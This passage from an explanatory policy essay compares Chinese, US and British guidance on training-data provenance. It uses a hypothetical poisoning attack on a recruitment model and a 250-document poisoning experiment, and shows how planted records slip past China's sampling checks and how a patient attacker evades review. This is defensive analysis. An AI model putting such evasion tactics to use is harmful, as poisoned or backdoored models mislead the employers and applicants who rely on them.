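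Voluntary guidance can also matter after something goes wrong. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs may come to treat the Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. A rejected applicant's lawyer could then ask why the recruitment firm kept no provenance records. While the Profile is a preliminary draft, this pressure would be weak, and a court could reasonably decide that a company had no reason to follow it yet.

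### China's data standards and the filing of services

China's main text on training data is *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652), a national standard that SAMR, the market regulator, issued in April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. Companies that build AI models, including Alibaba and Baidu, helped draft it. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is binding only if other rules require compliance.

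In China, the requirements get their binding force from a 2023 regulation on generative AI services. Providers whose public services can shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that a companion standard, GB/T 45654, supports the filing process. GB/T 45654 refers users to GB/T 45652 for the details of training data. A provider that can't satisfy officials may be unable to launch, and authorities can suspend a running service if its provider refuses to correct a breach. The recruitment tool would fall outside these rules because it scores applications for employers and doesn't generate content for the public.

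SAMR's source-tracing duties are stricter than the AI Act's. The provider must record the address of each web page it uses. For data from another organisation or person, it must record the dataset's name and origin and keep a legally valid contract, licence or authorisation. For data from users, it must record their permission and identifiers. It must also attach the source to each data sample as metadata, and separate and label training batches so that it can trace their content. If the recruitment firm followed SAMR's standard, each of the 20,000 purchased records would still be labelled with the supplier's name after the firm mixed them with its own. The AI Act does not clearly require this.

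A provider may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Before using the full dataset, the provider must also check at least 4,000 items manually and at least 10% of the data automatically. At least 96% of the manually checked items and 98% of the automatically checked data must be free of listed risks, which include political speech. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of the 2024 draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

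Data of one type, such as text in one language, must also come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1%. If every website counted as a separate source, no dataset could use more than 100 websites, which would rule out ordinary web crawls. Providers presumably define a source much more broadly than that.

SAMR's standard has weaker requirements for poisoned data than for unacceptable content. It recommends that providers look for poisoned data and repair or filter it, but the evaluation method marks this screening as optional, so a provider can skip it and still conform. The standard describes poison that lowers a model's overall performance and poison with particular features that makes the model fail on particular inputs, which would include backdoors. Providers must assess whether data is authentic. The recruitment attacker's invented applications should fail this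 assessment, but SAMR doesn't specify how to carry it out.

Two other texts could help. SAMR's *GenAI data annotation security specification* (2025) sets requirements for data labellers and for checks on their labels, and buyers can use it when they accept labelled data. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. According to GMT8 Press' *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025), providers would have to clean and label their training data to prevent poisoning and tampering. The proposal would make this mandatory for these services, where it is now only recommended.

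It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these requirements. CSET doubts that they can enforce the more demanding parts of GB/T 45654, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Filing gives officials leverage before a launch, but a provider may retrain its model many times afterwards.

### Numerical limits and 250 documents

China's limits are easy to check. If 5% of a dataset were unacceptable, a sample of 4,000 items would contain about 200 bad ones. The dataset would pass only if the sample contained 160 or fewer, which would happen about once in 500 samples. An independent inspector who drew a new sample would almost always reach the same result.

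The limits offer almost no protection against an attack that needs a few hundred documents. The largest training set in the 250-document experiment contained 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. The table applies China's two sampling checks to that dataset, with 250 poisoned documents, and to the recruitment firm's 100,000 records, 100 of them poisoned.

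| Dataset and check | Items inspected | Failures allowed | Planted items expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 million documents, manual | 4,000 | 160 | 0.004 |
| 260 million documents, automated | 26 million | 520,000 | 25 |
| 100,000 applications, manual | 4,000 | 160 | 4 |
| 100,000 applications, automated | 10,000 | 200 | 10 |

Inspectors would have about a 0.4% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in the large dataset, and about a 98% chance in the applications. The applications dataset would still pass, even if inspectors recognised every planted record in the sample. In practice they would count those records as clean, because an application with an odd phrase is neither illegal nor harmful.

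SAMR wrote these limits to control what a model learns to say, and a percentage makes some sense for that purpose. But requiring each source to supply at least 1% of the data works against a better safeguard, a cap on the number of records from any one source. In a dataset of 100,000 records, each source must supply at least 1,000, ten times as many as the recruitment attacker planted.

### Source records and contract terms

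An inspector can draw samples and look for the metadata to confirm that a developer follows a procedure for recording sources. SAMR's evaluation method calls for at least 1,000 samples of each type of data. This check shows that the sampled documents have a recorded source address, but not that the pages were harmless.

A source record stays useful as datasets grow, unlike a percentage limit. If researchers report that a website served poisoned pages, the developer can search its records for the site's address and find 250 documents as easily as 250,000. The records are less useful if the attacker posted comments on a popular site, because the developer would then have to search all the pages it took from that site.

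The British text is better than the Chinese one on recording when data was collected. Suppose an attacker bought an expired domain on 1 March, and a developer had downloaded pages from it in February and again in April. If the developer had recorded the dates, it could keep the February pages and delete the April ones. ETSI recommends recording both the address and the time for public data, but requires neither. SAMR requires the address of a web page but not the time, although it does require the time for text that a provider takes from another AI service. A developer that followed both texts would have a more complete record than either one guarantees.

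Contract terms are the easiest to check on paper, because the signed agreement either contains the clause or doesn't. They can also be more specific than a general standard. The recruitment firm could require its supplier to keep a history of edits for two years, report break-ins within three days and have a second person review large changes. With the edit history, the supplier could identify the account that added the 100 records and every other record that account had added or edited. A review of large changes might stop a careless attacker, but a patient one could avoid it by adding two records a day for 50 days.

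The firm would still have to check that the supplier kept the history, and a small supplier might not be able to pay for the damage. NIST suggests that buyers of AI security tools require vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data and to help after an incident. The same terms would be sensible for a recruitment tool. Nobody signs such terms for pages that a developer collects from the open web, so they protect against 250 poisoned pages only if the developer buys its text from a company that collected it.
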